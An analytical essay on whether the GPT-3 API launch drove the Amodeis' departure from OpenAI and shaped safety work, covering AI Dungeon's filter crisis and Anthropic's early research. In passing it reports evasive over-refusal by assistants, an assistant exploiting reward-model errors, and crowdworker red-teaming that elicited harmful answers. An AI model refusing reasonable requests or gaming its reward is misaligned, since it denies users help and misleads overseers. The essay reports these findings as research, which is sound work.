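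Each side has a reason to prefer one explanation. Some people at OpenAI told Roose that the Amodeis were power-hungry and used moral language to hide it, an explanation that suits OpenAI because it would rather not have lost them over safety. Anthropic's founders have at least as much at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company internally calls itself the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that by November 2026 it was a public company worth $1 trillion. Amodei's emails from 2017 and 2019 are better evidence than anything either side has said since, because a founding story about safety was not yet a commercial asset when he wrote them.

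Safety and power may not be competing explanations, because Amodei could have been both worried and ambitious. The two motives are also hard to tell apart from the reported behaviour. Someone who believes that a company's leaders will release dangerous systems needs power to stop them, while someone who simply wants power will find safety a useful argument for getting it. Both would ask for the same things, keep their work in private channels and try to exclude the same people.

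### "Market" and "public-good" companies

During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities that AGI would bring. Amodei thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

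The memo is the best evidence that commerce mattered to the split. Amodei wrote it before he left and before Anthropic had anything to advertise. He also criticized the kind of company OpenAI had become, rather than Altman's honesty or Brockman's temper. If product sales had been incidental to the quarrel, it would have been odd for him to dwell on the distinction between market and public-good companies.

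The memo's date limits its value as evidence. When Amodei wrote it, his group was already preparing to leave, and under the exit terms it would have a few weeks to recruit OpenAI's staff. A memo describing an ideal AI company would have helped them recruit. People who leave an organisation after years of quarrelling also tend to look for a principle that connects the quarrels, and they may sincerely believe in it even if it wasn't what motivated them at the time.

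Judging by his figures, Amodei was also less opposed to commerce than the phrase "drove out" suggests. He objected to the proportions, but still wanted a quarter of the company's effort to be commercial, though it is unclear whether effort is what the percentages measured. Roose reports that in a 2021 statement of his vision for Anthropic, Amodei imagined a research lab of about 50 people and estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. A lab that size could hardly raise that much from donations, so it would need investors and, eventually, a business for them to invest in.

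Anthropic has since grown to thousands of employees, and The Information reported annualised revenue of $70 billion in August 2026. Nolan writes that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. This later history is poor evidence that the founders never minded commerce. They may have minded it in 2020 and later changed their view, or found that they could not afford research on the largest models without sales, much as OpenAI's leaders had found a few years earlier.

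### The customer list, Kanye West and the veto

Three of the reported disputes concern the API or new products directly, and all three come from Roose's article. The first was over who could use GPT-3. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman for the list of customers approved for the private beta, and Altman sent him one. Amodei later said he had found a longer list of approved customers, which Altman had not mentioned.

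If he was right, the executive in charge of research did not know who had access to his own team's model while OpenAI was telling the public that it vetted every user. That would be a serious failure of misuse control. But betas add customers over time, so the second list could simply have been a later version of the first. 量子位 adds that Amodei suspected the leadership of bypassing the review process to speed up sales. 龙 doesn't mention this suspicion, and 量子位 mixes its own commentary into its summary, so the suspicion may be the website's inference.

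The summaries also differ on the date. In 龙's version the dispute happened during the private beta, so in June or later, while in 量子位's it happened as OpenAI prepared to open the API to outside customers. Either date is possible, since OpenAI had been demonstrating GPT-3 to companies that spring. In both versions the product caused the dispute, because there would have been no list without customers.

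The second dispute was about the musician Kanye West, whom Altman met in 2020 and offered a place in the beta. West had just posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award, which puts the episode around September, three months after the launch. Clark objected that West was too erratic to be given the model, and the offer went no further. The offer is evidence that commercial enthusiasm was eroding OpenAI's caution, but the outcome shows that the policy team could still block a user it thought unsuitable.

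Before the final break, Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying, including that the safety team be able to stop the release of any new product. According to 量子位, he wanted to lead this team himself. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped to force a compromise. Meanwhile, the seven had set up a private Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", where they discussed which researchers to take with them, how to raise money and how many processors they would need.

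Amodei's demand for a veto over products is the strongest link between the API and the departures, because a veto would be of little use in a lab without products. OpenAI reviewed every customer's application before launch and could refuse it, but on Roose's account no safety team had comparable power over OpenAI's own releases. Amodei was asking the company to accept a similar check.

It is harder to judge how much he cared about the answer. Someone who expects a refusal and has an alternative ready may be making a last attempt to stay or preparing a justification for leaving. OpenAI also had a reasonable basis for refusing. Few chief executives would let one department overrule them on every release, especially if they had recently accused its head of plotting against them.

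### Did the launch cause the split?

Most of the known quarrels had nothing to do with the API.

| Date | Quarrel | Connection with the API |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | The "Countries Plan" | None; it was a plan for raising money |
| 2018 | Altman's promises about who would be in charge | None |
| 2018 or 2019 | Brockman's wish to join the language project | None, though the project led to GPT-3 |
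| 2019 | Microsoft's power to veto a sale of OpenAI | Indirect; Microsoft was to help market the technology |
| Early 2020 | Altman's accusation of plotting | None reported |
| March 2020 | The executives' reviews of each other | None reported |
| 2020 | The list of beta customers | Direct |
| About September 2020 | The offer to Kanye West | Direct |
| Late 2020 | The safety team's veto | Direct |

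Amodei had also considered leaving before the launch, in 2017 over the Countries Plan and again in 2019, when he looked at moving to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. At that point Kaplan suggested taking everyone who cared about safety and starting a company. The idea for Anthropic and the distrust that made it attractive therefore predate the API.

Amodei's grievances were older than the launch, but a newer event could still have prompted him to leave. He had stayed through the layoffs and broken promises of 2017 and 2018, and in November 2019 he accepted a promotion on terms meant to keep the peace. A year later he was negotiating his exit, so something had changed. The launch took place during that year, but so did the accusation of plotting and the peer reviews, which ended the truce within months and before any customer had paid for GPT-3. OpenAI also licensed the model to Microsoft in September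 2020, although none of these accounts describes the licence as mattering to those who left.

GPT-3 may also have affected the timing by making it much easier for the group to raise money than it would have been in 2019. The group had just built the best language model in the world, and its performance strongly supported Amodei's 2017 argument that larger models work better. By the autumn of 2020 investors could see the results for themselves. On this view, the research result made it possible to leave, and the group might have left at much the same time even if OpenAI had not released GPT-3.

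The commercial explanation is stronger if it starts in 2019. The for-profit arm and Microsoft's investment gave OpenAI obligations that Amodei thought could override its promises, and he said so in writing that year. The API then gave him concrete examples, with customers and a release process that he could not control. This would make commerce one cause of the departures and the launch a late stage of commercialization, which does not support the claim that June 2020 was the dividing line.

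Amodei's conditions for staying are the closest thing to a test of what would have happened without a product. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Closing the API would not have met either condition.

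## Who wanted the safeguards: customers, OpenAI or outsiders?

"Product demand" can mean that customers asked OpenAI for safety, or that having customers made OpenAI impose it. We would expect customers to have mostly welcomed safeguards they had asked for, but to have complained about ones OpenAI imposed, looked for ways around them and sometimes left.

The best-documented case is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game and one of the API's showcase applications. In April 2021 OpenAI told Latitude, the startup behind the game, to stop players from generating sexual stories involving children. Latitude agreed with the aim, but players protested against how it carried out the order. Latitude later switched from OpenAI to another main supplier.

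### AI Dungeon moves to GPT-3

Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. According to Utah Business, the game had more than a million players within six weeks. It ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had just published in full.

Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players soon found that the game wrote fluently about sex. Others complained that it brought up sex unprompted, for instance when they tried to mount a dragon. In the early months, players also posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words, though some players thought this improved the erotica because the model used euphemisms instead. OpenAI could not intervene, because anyone could run GPT-2 without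 its permission.

Latitude moved AI Dungeon to GPT-3 in July 2020, after it and OpenAI had spent several weeks testing the model on players and training it on the game's data. Latitude named this version "Dragon" and offered it to paying subscribers. OpenAI used the game in its marketing to show what GPT-3 could do, and said on its website that AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day.

OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired found that it did not require this of Latitude. The most likely reason is that the filters would have spoiled the game, which Latitude later said needed topics such as fantasy violence. If so, OpenAI waived a safeguard for a customer it was using in its advertising, and commercial interests at first weakened its efforts to prevent misuse, though they later strengthened them.

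Latitude wasn't asking for stricter rules. In February 2021 its chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the company was working on the excess of pornography but didn't intend to police players' stories. He preferred to give players ways to avoid content they didn't want to see.

### OpenAI's order in April 2021

In April 2021, nine months after AI Dungeon moved to GPT-3, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were generating sexual stories about children. It asked Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called this an easy decision and told Wired, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want."

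Steven Adler joined OpenAI shortly after the API launch and worked on product safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. In a 2025 interview, he said his team noticed in 2021 that "an uncomfortable amount of this traffic was devolving into all sorts of sexual fantasies" (quoted in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*). On this account, the pressure came from OpenAI's own staff. Adler was criticising OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, so he had a reason to stress how bad things had been, but OpenAI also said in 2021 that its own monitoring had found the stories.

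AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives a different account of the start, saying that Latitude became aware of the stories in early 2021 and approached OpenAI to discuss them. Both accounts could be true if Latitude raised the subject and OpenAI then found more than either had expected. But Latitude wrote its version after changing suppliers, and Walton's comments in February make it hard to believe that the company was pressing for a crackdown.

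The next decision was more clearly OpenAI's. By Latitude's account, OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit depictions of the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude supported the change but had to choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's stricter one. Latitude wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

OpenAI's filter would have blocked much of Latitude's game. A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. The filter gave all sexual text the same label, so it could not separate the stories OpenAI had forbidden from the adult fiction Latitude wanted to keep. OpenAI did not release the Moderation endpoint, which could make that distinction, until more than a year later.

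### The players' revolt

Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling anyone. Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and guessed at the reason. The next day Latitude explained that it was testing a system to block sexual content involving minors. Screen Rant quotes the company's statement that it had "zero tolerance" for such content but remained committed to "freedom of thought and expression". Latitude also promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

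The filter made obvious mistakes, such as flagging a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after the player used a swear word. In the same player's story about a mother, the game would not mention her children or let her hug them goodbye. Walton said these flags were errors and that Latitude would let players report them.

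Latitude also let the system ban players automatically, and later admitted that some bans were wrong. Some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Community members found unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to adapt the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe data too. Partly because OpenAI had filtered GPT-3's training data only lightly, a player could type something innocent, receive a forbidden passage from the model and be banned for it.

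The loss of privacy angered players at least as much as the errors did. Latitude said its staff would review flagged text and, if a flag looked correct, might read the player's other stories. Many players had been writing things they would not have shown to anyone. One told Vice that they used the game to work through their experience of childhood sexual assault, and compared the new policy to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. The player did not feel that Latitude had made the changes to protect victims like them.

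Few of the players reporters interviewed defended the forbidden stories. The players objected to the errors and to strangers reading private fiction, and some feared that Latitude would ban more later. Their complaints are good evidence that they had not asked for this safeguard, but weaker evidence that they would have opposed any safeguard against the same content.

The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 about three weeks after the change. Part of the fall came from a campaign by angry players to lower the game's scores, so the rating exaggerates how much the average player minded. Some players did look elsewhere. Utah Business reported that the chat server of NovelAI, a new rival, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before its product had reached an early test version. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-source model that OpenAI did not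 control, so OpenAI could not prevent determined players from using another model to write stories it blocked on its own.

### The data leak and the August compromise

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 fragments of players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at a company called Taskup, which worked for OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor's job was to label text to help OpenAI better detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had passed on the stories without its knowledge or permission. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

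Latitude did not promptly tell its players about the leak. It blames its lawyers, and adds that OpenAI insisted on approving all its communications at the time and was slow to do so. If OpenAI had that control, Latitude wasn't in a strong position to demand safeguards from it.

By August the two companies had agreed on a less restrictive arrangement. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that requests which triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked. The player could continue, but with slower responses. Latitude stopped moderating stories by hand the same month.

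The compromise suggests that OpenAI cared most about not being associated with violent or sexual stories. If a story broke OpenAI's rules but not Latitude's, a model other than GPT-3 could still write it for the player, so the arrangement did little to change what people could read. OpenAI may have thought, reasonably, that it was responsible only for its own model. But if its main concern had been the effect of such stories on players, it would have had little reason to accept the arrangement.

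Latitude later had more freedom to choose its own safeguards because it no longer depended on a single supplier. It kept the ban on content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, and its *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* explains that it enforces this by restricting the model without penalising players. It does not moderate unpublished single-player stories, according to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*. These policies are the nearest thing to a record of what the customer itself wanted, which was a narrow limit on the model without the broader filters, bans or human readers. This evidence is imperfect, since the scandal may have changed Latitude's views and its newer suppliers may have their own rules.

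### Safeguards that customers liked

AI Dungeon was an extreme case because it let people write almost anything, and sexual fiction was a large part of its appeal. A bank or school using GPT-3 would have had different worries, and OpenAI could cite safeguards that such customers appreciated.

In its March 2022 account of running the API, OpenAI described "synergies between safety and utility". Its examples included rate limits, which also helped developers control costs, and InstructGPT, which developers preferred because it stayed on task. OpenAI also expected commercial value from its research on using information from the Internet to answer questions truthfully.

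As far as OpenAI's account shows, none of these safeguards began as a customer request. OpenAI called the benefit of rate limits "unexpected", and InstructGPT came out of its alignment research. Customers' approval can explain why a company keeps a safeguard and spends more on it, but not why the company introduced it before anyone had tried it.

Customer demand is a more plausible explanation for the Moderation endpoint of 2022. When Markov and colleagues announced it, they noted that developers would no longer have to build and maintain their own classifiers. Latitude had rushed to build its own the year before, with miserable results, so the need was real. Developers could use the tool only on text from OpenAI's own API, which makes sense if the company wanted to police its own product and give customers a reason to stay. There is no record of a customer asking for the tool, although it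 would be surprising if none had.

Latitude is the clearest example of a customer wanting control over output. AI Dungeon's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written about six months after the API launch, describes steering the model by changing how likely it was to use particular words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. At the model's default settings, adding *b* to a token's logit multiplies its odds of coming next by *e^b*, so a bias of −2 cuts those odds to about 14% of what they were, and a bias of +2 makes them about seven times as high. Latitude applied such biases to lists of words according to the game settings.

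Players' complaints about unwanted sex scenes had also led to safe mode, which they could turn off. In both cases users got protection from output they did not want. The April 2021 filter instead restricted what users could do, to protect other people or OpenAI. Customers will often pay to avoid bad output, but they have much less reason to pay for a rule that stops them from getting what they want.

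OpenAI used the economic term "negative externality", which means harm to people outside a transaction. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which may suit content producers but damage the information everyone else relies on. Neither the copywriter nor the client has a commercial reason to ask for a limit. The same is true of spam, propaganda and harassment, which made up most of what OpenAI's misuse rules prohibited.

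### Safeguards that OpenAI loosened

Customers more often wanted less misuse control than more, which suggests that they were not the main force behind safety work. When OpenAI removed the waitlist in November 2021, it said that it had made launching applications "faster and more streamlined while adding new safety features". In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, it also promised to keep simplifying the process and to allow more kinds of use. A few months later, it listed "minimizing excessive friction" among its aims for the safety requirements it set developers.

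OpenAI also loosened its production review. It replaced the original pre-launch form with a "simplified App Review form", and in late 2022 it stopped requiring approval, a change it later presented as a response to customers' feedback. This is the only safeguard in the group for which OpenAI publicly credited its customers with the decision, and they had asked for it to be removed.

Removing a safeguard doesn't always make a product less safe. The limits on output length, for example, had done little to prevent violations. Customers' impatience may have helped by forcing OpenAI to find out which of its rules worked. But customers complain about rules that get in their way, including effective ones.

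OpenAI also tightened some rules while making access easier. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reports that OpenAI's November 2021 ban on sexually explicit content extended to projects that knowingly let others generate it. OpenAI was opening the API to almost anyone in the countries it served, seven months after the crisis at AI Dungeon, one of its best-known applications. The ban covered the use that had made AI Dungeon popular, and OpenAI must have known that some customers would dislike it.

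Four years later the pressure was in the other direction. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults generate erotica. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports one specialist's view that the company needed the "quick money", although Altman had spoken of resisting products that would "juice growth or revenue". Altman said that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the feature in December 2025 and again in March 2026, saying it had to concentrate on improvements that mattered to more users. Customers wanted the restriction lifted, and by OpenAI's account it stayed partly because other customers wanted other improvements first.

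### Outsiders and the fear of bad publicity

Outsiders had warned about GPT-3 from the start. In 2020, journalists, programmers and researchers showed that it could produce antisemitic remarks and extremist propaganda, and OpenAI answered such concerns by promising to vet its customers carefully. But the Vice and Wired articles about AI Dungeon came out after Latitude introduced its new filter, so they can't have caused OpenAI's order. Players had posted about the problem more than a year earlier, and OpenAI isn't known to have responded.

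OpenAI may also have wanted safeguards because it feared bad publicity. Karen Hao, interviewed in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, links the company's work on a moderation filter to its attempts to expand commercially. She says OpenAI realised that a model which could write anything might produce racist abuse for millions of users, and that this would be a "huge PR crisis". A reporter interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review is kinder, saying OpenAI had very good reason not to want its chatbot to be abusive or hateful. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the product prompted the work without customers having to ask for it.

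Building the filter harmed some people who were neither customers nor OpenAI staff. Hao met workers in Kenya who labelled some of the worst text on the Internet for OpenAI, as well as text that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write. She found that they suffered the same kinds of psychological trauma as social media moderators. Employees of the outsourcing company Sama told a Columbia Journalism Review interviewee much the same.

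The table sets out who first wanted each safeguard, as far as the record shows, and who bore the cost.

| Safeguard | Who asked for it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mode in AI Dungeon | Players who complained of unwanted sexual text | Latitude |
| Filter of April 2021 in AI Dungeon | OpenAI; Latitude agreed with the aim | Latitude and its players |
| Production review | OpenAI | Developers, through delay; OpenAI's reviewers |
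| Rate limits | OpenAI | Developers with heavy use; others gained control of spending |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's researchers; customers preferred it later | OpenAI |
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI; no recorded request from a customer | OpenAI and the people who labelled its data |

Only safe mode clearly began with users, and Latitude built it while the game was still running on GPT-2. The table is a small selection, and it probably understates customers' influence, because OpenAI announced its own initiatives while developers' private emails are not on the public record. Still, if customers had been the main source of misuse controls, OpenAI would probably have credited them with suggesting some of them in at least one of its many posts about safety.

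### What "demand" means in the dividing-line claim

If the dividing-line claim means that customers wanted the safeguards, it is mostly wrong about misuse control. OpenAI imposed the rules of 2020 and 2021, and customers put up with them, negotiated exceptions or left. The claim is more accurate about alignment research, where customers' approval probably helped sustain work that OpenAI's researchers had started.

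The claim is much stronger if "demand" refers to what running a product required of OpenAI. AI Dungeon had the same problem on GPT-2 as on GPT-3, with many of the same players. OpenAI acted only after it became the game's supplier, when it could see the traffic and cut off access, and when its own name was on the text. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, and it supports 2020 as the turning point. But OpenAI supplied the game for nine months before intervening, and exempted it from the standard filters during that time. Becoming the supplier gave OpenAI the power and a reason to act, but it acted only once its staff had built a system that showed them what players were writing.

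"Product pressure" would therefore be more accurate than "product demand", because it covers OpenAI's fear of scandal and its responsibility for its own model, as well as customers' wishes, which often conflicted with them. A safeguard that protects users from bad output can pay for itself, but one that protects other people from users depends on the company's willingness to annoy its customers and sometimes to lose them, as OpenAI lost most of Latitude's business.

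## Does safety work need a product? OpenAI and Anthropic after the split

If OpenAI worked on safety mainly because of pressure from its product, a similar lab with nothing to sell should have done much less safety work. Anthropic was such a lab from early 2021 until March 2023, when it began selling access to its language model, Claude. In that period, people who had built GPT-3 together worked at two separate companies: OpenAI, which had tens of thousands of developers using its models, and Anthropic, which had very few outside users.

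### Research, product and safety under Murati

In December 2020, OpenAI announced Amodei's departure and a reorganisation meant to bring research, product and safety closer together. Mira Murati became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety "a key part of Mira's new role".

An executive in charge of both research and products could delay a release until safety researchers had finished their tests, or could move those researchers onto work for the next release. OpenAI did not say which it intended. Murati argued that putting models into products would give the company experience with safe deployment. She also promised that OpenAI would keep publishing research on the impact and challenges of AI "independent of our immediate product goals", which can be checked against what its researchers did next.

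### The alignment researchers who stayed

In his 2022 post, Hilton disputed some outsiders' belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. Apart from the people working on interpretability, the main alignment group at the time of the split was the seven-member Reflection team. When Hilton wrote, four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic.

Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of the post, which is a reason to be careful with its opinions, but outsiders can check this count. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) marks the team's members in its author list: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Paul Christiano, who led the team. Ouyang, Wu and Lowe later worked on InstructGPT, so part of the group that had developed RLHF for language models stayed and applied it to the product.

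The count leaves out Chris Olah's interpretability group, though, and Hilton acknowledged that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several of Olah's former colleagues stayed, but most of them moved to other work. The count also leaves out people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked as engineers or in other roles. One commenter thought this omission made Hilton's statement misleading, though literally true. Hilton added a warning that the number did not give a complete picture, and later regretted bringing up the split at all.

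OpenAI therefore kept much of its ability to train models on human feedback, which customers valued, but lost most of its research into how models work inside, for which they had no obvious use. Olah's departure is a simpler explanation for this than OpenAI choosing to keep what it could sell. According to Hilton, OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely let researchers choose their research directions. Under that arrangement, a field can lapse when its leader leaves, even if no manager decides against it.

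### What OpenAI's researchers did next

Hilton's four examples of OpenAI's recent alignment research included InstructGPT, which served the API directly, and WebGPT, which Hilton led. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that looked up answers on the web and cited the pages it used. Hilton wanted to explore how to make models truthful and how people could supervise them, but OpenAI also expected such research to have commercial value.

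The remaining projects, on books and self-criticism, weren't built for a product, though a book summariser could have become one. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the book. In 2022 they trained models to criticise their own summaries, which helped people notice flaws. Both projects addressed how to supervise an AI system whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided, a problem that customers did not yet have. Murati's promise of research independent of product goals held for at least this part of the work.

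People dispute how much safety research this adds up to. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers, excluding applied staff who worked on commercial activities such as reviewing API applications. A critic put the figure for the same year at about 10 full-time researchers or slightly fewer, mainly because they regarded WebGPT and InstructGPT as work on making models more capable. The two disagreed about whether research still counts as safety work when it also makes a better product, and estimates of how much safety work OpenAI did under commercial conditions depend heavily on that question.

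### Anthropic's research before Claude

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. In the company's announcement (Anthropic, 2021), Dario Amodei said that it expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" and to deploy systems later. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei likewise said that the company was then doing research and might pursue revenue later (Future of Life Institute, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, 2022).

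The company's first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021), tested how far simple methods could make a model helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before each request. Large models given this prompt became better at picking out good answers and lost almost nothing on other tasks. The researchers also found that training on ranked preferences worked much better than imitating good examples when answers varied by degree, as summaries do, but that the choice of method made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails a test.

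Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set of choices did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful. Training on both sets produced assistants that were helpful and much less harmful. Small models got worse at standard language tests after this training, but larger ones mostly improved.

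OpenAI had put off training InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, partly because its customers' applications might have needed different limits. Anthropic had no customers and trained its models to decline harmful requests from the start. This comparison of only two projects is weak evidence that a product can affect which safety problem a lab tackles first.

Some of the paper's other results would have meant little to a customer. For much of the training, the gain in score grew roughly in line with the square root of the model's drift from its starting point, measured as KL divergence:

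gain in score ≈ c × √KL, where c is a constant

Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the drift. The researchers also split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first to train an assistant and the second to check it. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the first scored the assistant higher than the second did, a sign that the assistant was learning to exploit errors in the first model.

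For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make models say harmful things, across three model sizes and four model types. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Prompting a model with examples of good behaviour barely helped against these attacks, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier results on fixed tests.

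Anthropic could buy this data cheaply. It paid most of the crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so at those rates the whole collection would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000. But about 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, all of whom Anthropic had asked to make the model misbehave. Such data can show what a model will do under attack, while OpenAI's traffic also showed what people tried for their own reasons, such as medical spam.

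Anthropic's assistants were also evasive, a fault customers would soon have complained about. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and a model that met one objectionable question could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced people's judgments about harm with about ten written principles. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, it first recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrote the answer to explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a model judge which of two answers better fitted a principle, and used those judgments in place of human ones for reinforcement learning, though people still judged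 helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. The test favoured the new method somewhat, because Anthropic had told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

### Was Anthropic already preparing a product?

Anthropic had no product on sale when it did this research, but it was studying something very like one. Askell and colleagues chose a general assistant for a scientific reason: people can ask it anything and so expose many kinds of failure. But customers would also want a polite assistant that answers questions, writes code and edits documents. Bai and colleagues noted in the April 2022 paper that aligned models were likely to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than untrained ones.

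Constitutional AI is doubtful evidence that safety work can be done without a product, since it came out only three months before Claude went on sale and may have been part of the preparations. *Anthropic*, an investment firm's profile of the company by Guo, Ao and colleagues, dates the first closed testing of Claude to April 2022 and lists Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo among the partners. The profile is unreliable on technical matters. It lists the first Claude at 430 million parameters, although Anthropic had been publishing research on models with 52 billion since 2021. But if it is right about the partners, Anthropic was dealing with possible customers well before 2023.

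Anthropic describes the same period differently in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It says it began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* adds that selected outside researchers had access from 2022, before Claude was on sale. Both accounts could be true, because a company can study a model and show it to a few businesses at the same time.

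The 2021 paper is better evidence than Constitutional AI because Anthropic published it 15 months before it had a product. Anthropic's interpretability research is even better evidence. By 2022 the company had worked out part of the mathematics inside small language models and had begun to explain how larger ones pick up patterns from their prompts. This research made no difference that a customer would have noticed in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI, which had customers, had mostly stopped doing such research.

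### The same people with different funders

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which at first had no product, is not a fair experiment because the two groups of researchers were connected. Anthropic's founders came straight from OpenAI and brought their research interests with them. Its first funding announcement listed GPT-3, scaling laws, interpretability and learning from human preferences among the team's earlier work. Researchers at the two labs also kept in touch. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic thanked Leike and Wu, who were then working on alignment at OpenAI, for comments on a draft, and Christiano for helpful discussions.

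This overlap weakens the comparison in two ways. Anthropic may have done so much safety research because of who its founders were, and researchers less interested in the subject might have done little without a product that gave them a reason to. The founders had also spent six months at OpenAI while it was selling GPT-3 to developers. They may have learned some of what they knew about how language models fail from OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI's API could have contributed to Anthropic's research.

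Anthropic also needed money. Askell and colleagues report that their largest model took about 1.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, nearly 40% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Anthropic considered models of this size essential to its safety research. In *Core views on AI safety*, it argued that some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, work only on large models, and that the most serious dangers may not appear in smaller ones. If so, a lab that wants to do this research needs customers or very generous backers.

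Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on the risks of AI for years, led Anthropic's first round of investment. In 2022 Anthropic announced another $580 million, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic had around 40 employees at the time, so it had raised about $14.5 million per employee in that round, more than most research groups could expect. FTX went bankrupt that November, so Anthropic could not have raised more money from Bankman-Fried. It started selling Claude four months later, but there is no evidence that the bankruptcy was the reason.

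Even patient investors also expect something in return. Amodei told them in 2021 that Anthropic meant to deploy its systems eventually, so one could still object that the prospect of a product funded the research from the start.

Christiano's next project, the Alignment Research Center, is a third case. He founded it in 2021 as a nonprofit with no product. Much of its early research was theoretical, for instance on how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, and did not require the centre to have a large model of its own. The centre was much smaller than either company, but the prospect of sales does not explain its work.

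### What a product is necessary for

The research at the two companies overlapped more than their commercial positions would suggest.

| Kind of work | OpenAI, 2021–2022 | Anthropic before March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling outside users | Application reviews, usage rules, monitoring and filters | Access for selected researchers and, reportedly, a few business partners |
| Training on human judgments | InstructGPT, mostly on API users' prompts | Assistants trained on crowdworkers' conversations |
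| Looking for harmful behaviour | Misuse found in API traffic; tests of customers' applications | 38,961 attacks by paid crowdworkers |
| Supervising work that people cannot easily check | Summaries of books; models that criticise their own answers | Constitutional AI |
| Interpretability | Mostly stopped | A main area of research |

Of the kinds of safety work in the table, only controlling outside users clearly depended on having many of them. Anthropic did all the other kinds without selling a product, and it did more interpretability work than OpenAI.

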